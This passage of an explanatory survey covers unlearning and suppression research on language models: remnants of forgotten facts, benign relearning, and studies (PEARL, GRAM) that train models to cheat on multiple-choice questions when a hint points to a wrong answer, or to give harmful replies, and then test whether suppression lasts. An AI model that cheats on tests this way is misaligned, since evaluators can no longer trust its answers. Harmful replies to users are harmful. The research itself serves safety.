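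A model can also stop stating a fact without any attempt at unlearning. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained a model on new facts one after another and tracked the log-probability of a sentence stating each fact. The share of the original gain that remains is

(ℓ_now − ℓ_original) / (ℓ_learned − ℓ_original)

If a fact's log-probability rose from −40 to −10 when the model learned it and later fell to −19.3, the share of the rise that remains is 20.7/30, or 69%. This was the average share for facts that the model had learned from repeated statements and could no longer give in any answer. In 54 failed cases, 68.8% of the answers gave the newest fact instead. A large trace of the old fact apparently remained in the weights, but questions no longer elicited that fact.

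### What harmless training can bring back

Retraining is a stricter test than questioning, but it needs a control because it can also teach a model facts from scratch. One solution is to retrain on some of the forgotten facts and test only the others. Deeb and Roger did this with facts that models had learned in pretraining. They report in the abstract, on the site of the research programme MATS, that 88% of the original accuracy could be recovered after existing unlearning methods were used. They also warn that tests on recently added facts may make unlearning look more robust than it is.

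In the comments on *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a LessWrong post, the researchers describe teaching a model facts by training one set of layers, then applying gradient ascent to other layers. The facts were still recoverable. An adapter in layers that don't store the relevant knowledge may therefore hide that knowledge more often than it removes it.

Another control is a model that never learned the material. *From Dormant to Deleted* used one in a study of image classifiers. After unlearning, the classifiers' accuracy on the forgotten images was around 50%. Further training on only the retained images raised it to nearly 100%. A classifier retrained from scratch without the forgotten images stayed at 50% after the same further training, so the unlearned classifiers must have kept information about those images.

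*Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* suggests that most unlearning methods change the weights only slightly and leave the structure behind a capability intact, so when training resumes, reconnecting that structure takes a smaller change than building a new one.

*Benign relearning* is the return of forgotten material after harmless fine-tuning. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that it depended more on the form of the sentences in the later training data than on their subject, so keeping the forgotten subject out of that data may not prevent it. They made Llama-2-7b-chat unlearn ten of TOFU's invented authors and checked whether it could still give their full names. They then fine-tuned it on one of two harmless datasets. One contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born, and the other contained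 questions asking for the full names of different authors.

To compare the form of two sentences, Yoon and colleagues counted the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits) / (length of the longer sentence)

By this measure "cat" and "cart" have a similarity of 0.75. The average similarity to the forgotten questions was 0.23 for the set about the same authors and 0.45 for the set about different ones. Training on the second set consistently restored more of the forgotten names after unlearning with gradient ascent, NPO and a third method, SCRUB. At one stage of gradient ascent, many steps of training on questions about the same authors restored no forgotten names, while a few steps on name questions about other people restored some. This is surprising because questions about the forgotten authors can contain the names the model had to recover.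 Perhaps unlearning had mostly blocked one way of answering, and training on similar questions unblocked it.

An earlier benchmark, BLUR, concluded that the subject matter of the training text was decisive. But its training sets differed in size, so the model trained for more steps on some than on others. When Yoon and colleagues used the same number of steps for every set and took the best result from each, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. For questions about Harry Potter, meaningless filler text recovered about as much as text about Harry Potter.

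Yoon and colleagues recommend rewriting the forget set in many sentence forms before unlearning. They report that this suppresses benign relearning, speeds up forgetting and reduces the loss of other abilities. It adds little work, because a developer who wants forgetting to cover reworded questions needs those rewordings anyway. The main experiments concern invented facts, so it is less clear how well this works for harmful requests.

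### Which kinds of suppression last

The most direct evidence on whether a behaviour stays suppressed comes from He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. They trained two misbehaving versions each of Qwen3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B. One version cheated on multiple-choice questions whenever the prompt contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The other learned to write insecure code and then gave harmful replies to many kinds of unrelated questions, such as suggesting expired medicines to someone who was bored.

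They then tried to suppress each behaviour with four methods. Supervised fine-tuning trained the cheating models on correct reasoning that ignored the hint. Gradient ascent made the cheating answers less likely. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used in RULE, rewarded the true answer and penalised the planted one. PEARL, He and colleagues' own method, extends GRPO by saving cheating answers from the misbehaving model, cutting them off at random points and rewarding the model for reaching the right answer from there.

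This addresses a weakness also seen in NSRU, where a model trained only on safe answers could still complete most of an old answer when given its first words.

The table shows the results for cheating before any further training. For each model, the first column gives the share of questions on which a hint changed a correct answer to the planted one, and the second gives accuracy on questions with a hint.

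| Version | GPT-OSS-20B: followed hint | Correct despite hint | Qwen3-4B: followed hint | Correct despite hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.1% | 43.0% | 19.8% | 42.9% |
| Trained to cheat | 70.3% | 14.0% | 71.9% | 9.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 51.1% | 3.9% | 45.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 44.7% | 31.8% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 50.8% | 74.8% | 1.3% |
| GRPO after fine-tuning | 7.2% | 48.6% | 1.3% | 41.6% |
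| PEARL | 2.0% | 55.4% | 1.6% | 48.1% |

Gradient ascent had the lowest cheating rate on Qwen, but only because the model almost never gave the right answer to a question with a hint either. On GPT-OSS it left more than half of the cheating in place. PEARL did best overall, but its lead over supervised fine-tuning on GPT-OSS (2.0% against 5.9%) amounts to only four or five questions per run, averaged over three runs. The test had 200 questions, and the cheating rate counts only those that a model got right without a hint.

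He and colleagues tested whether the suppression would last by training the models further, either on the data that had caused the misbehaviour or on 6,000 ordinary reasoning examples. After supervised fine-tuning, the behaviour often returned easily. In most settings, it returned least often after PEARL. PEARL's advantage was clearest on GPT-OSS and on harmful replies to unrelated questions, where developers have no hint to target and must rely on general safety data.

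Supervised fine-tuning lasted longer in one case, where Qwen had learned to cheat and was then given a lot of the original cheating data. A simple method may therefore be enough when the developer knows exactly what triggers the behaviour. For a broad behaviour, practice at recovering from a bad start seems to matter more. Neither result shows that the behaviour was removed, because the models only learned to respond differently.

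### When hiding is enough

Requiring removal may seem excessive for a hosted model, because its users can send only text, and a behaviour that no message brings back is effectively gone for them. Keeping the knowledge also lets the model still recognise dangerous requests and lets the developer give trusted users access to that knowledge. *TULIP* accepts that refusals may be desirable for safety, even though a model that had never seen the data would behave differently.

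This argument holds only if messages can't bring the behaviour back and the weights don't change. In several studies, rewording questions recovered supposedly removed information without any access to the weights. Developers also keep training hosted models, and some let customers fine-tune them, which can bring the behaviour back even if nobody intends harm (benign relearning). The weights could also be stolen, or the developer could later publish them.

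Hiding a harmful behaviour can be enough for a hosted model if the developer repeats all its tests after every update and can withdraw a version that fails. Once the weights are public, nobody can withdraw them or test every retrained copy. Hiding is also not enough when someone asks for their personal data to be deleted. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) observes that models that handle both images and text can refuse to answer while still retaining the knowledge.

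### Making knowledge removable from the start

If dangerous knowledge is so hard to remove after training, developers could instead keep it separate during training. The simplest approach is to leave it out of the training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering individual tokens can do this cheaply and without perfect labels. But filtering produces a single model with fixed abilities, so a developer who wanted a version with that knowledge for a vetted virology laboratory would have to train it separately.

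GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which AE Studio developed with Anthropic, avoids the second training run. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains that GRAM adds extra neurons to every layer and divides them into modules, one for each dangerous subject. On ordinary text, the model learns as usual. On virology text, the model can use its general knowledge to predict the next word, but training freezes the general weights and updates only the virology module. The virology knowledge therefore collects in that module and can be removed by deleting it.

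Deleting an unlearning adapter brings the knowledge back, whereas GRAM stores the knowledge in modules that a developer can delete. With four modules, each on or off, one training run gives 16 versions of the model.

In tests with virology, computer security, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, deleting a GRAM module worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, and general performance did not suffer. GRAM was also about as resistant as filtering to attempts to train the knowledge back in, whereas a small amount of fine-tuning reversed the effect of an unlearning method applied after training. In further experiments on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, the gap between having a module and deleting it was wider in larger models.

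AE Studio (2026) promotes GRAM as a way to publish weights safely, but the evidence is still preliminary. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models or tested it on a model of that size. The experiments measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could carry out dangerous tasks. GRAM also has to be part of the original training, so it can't help someone who already has a finished model. Some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that neither GRAM nor filtering could separate them cleanly.
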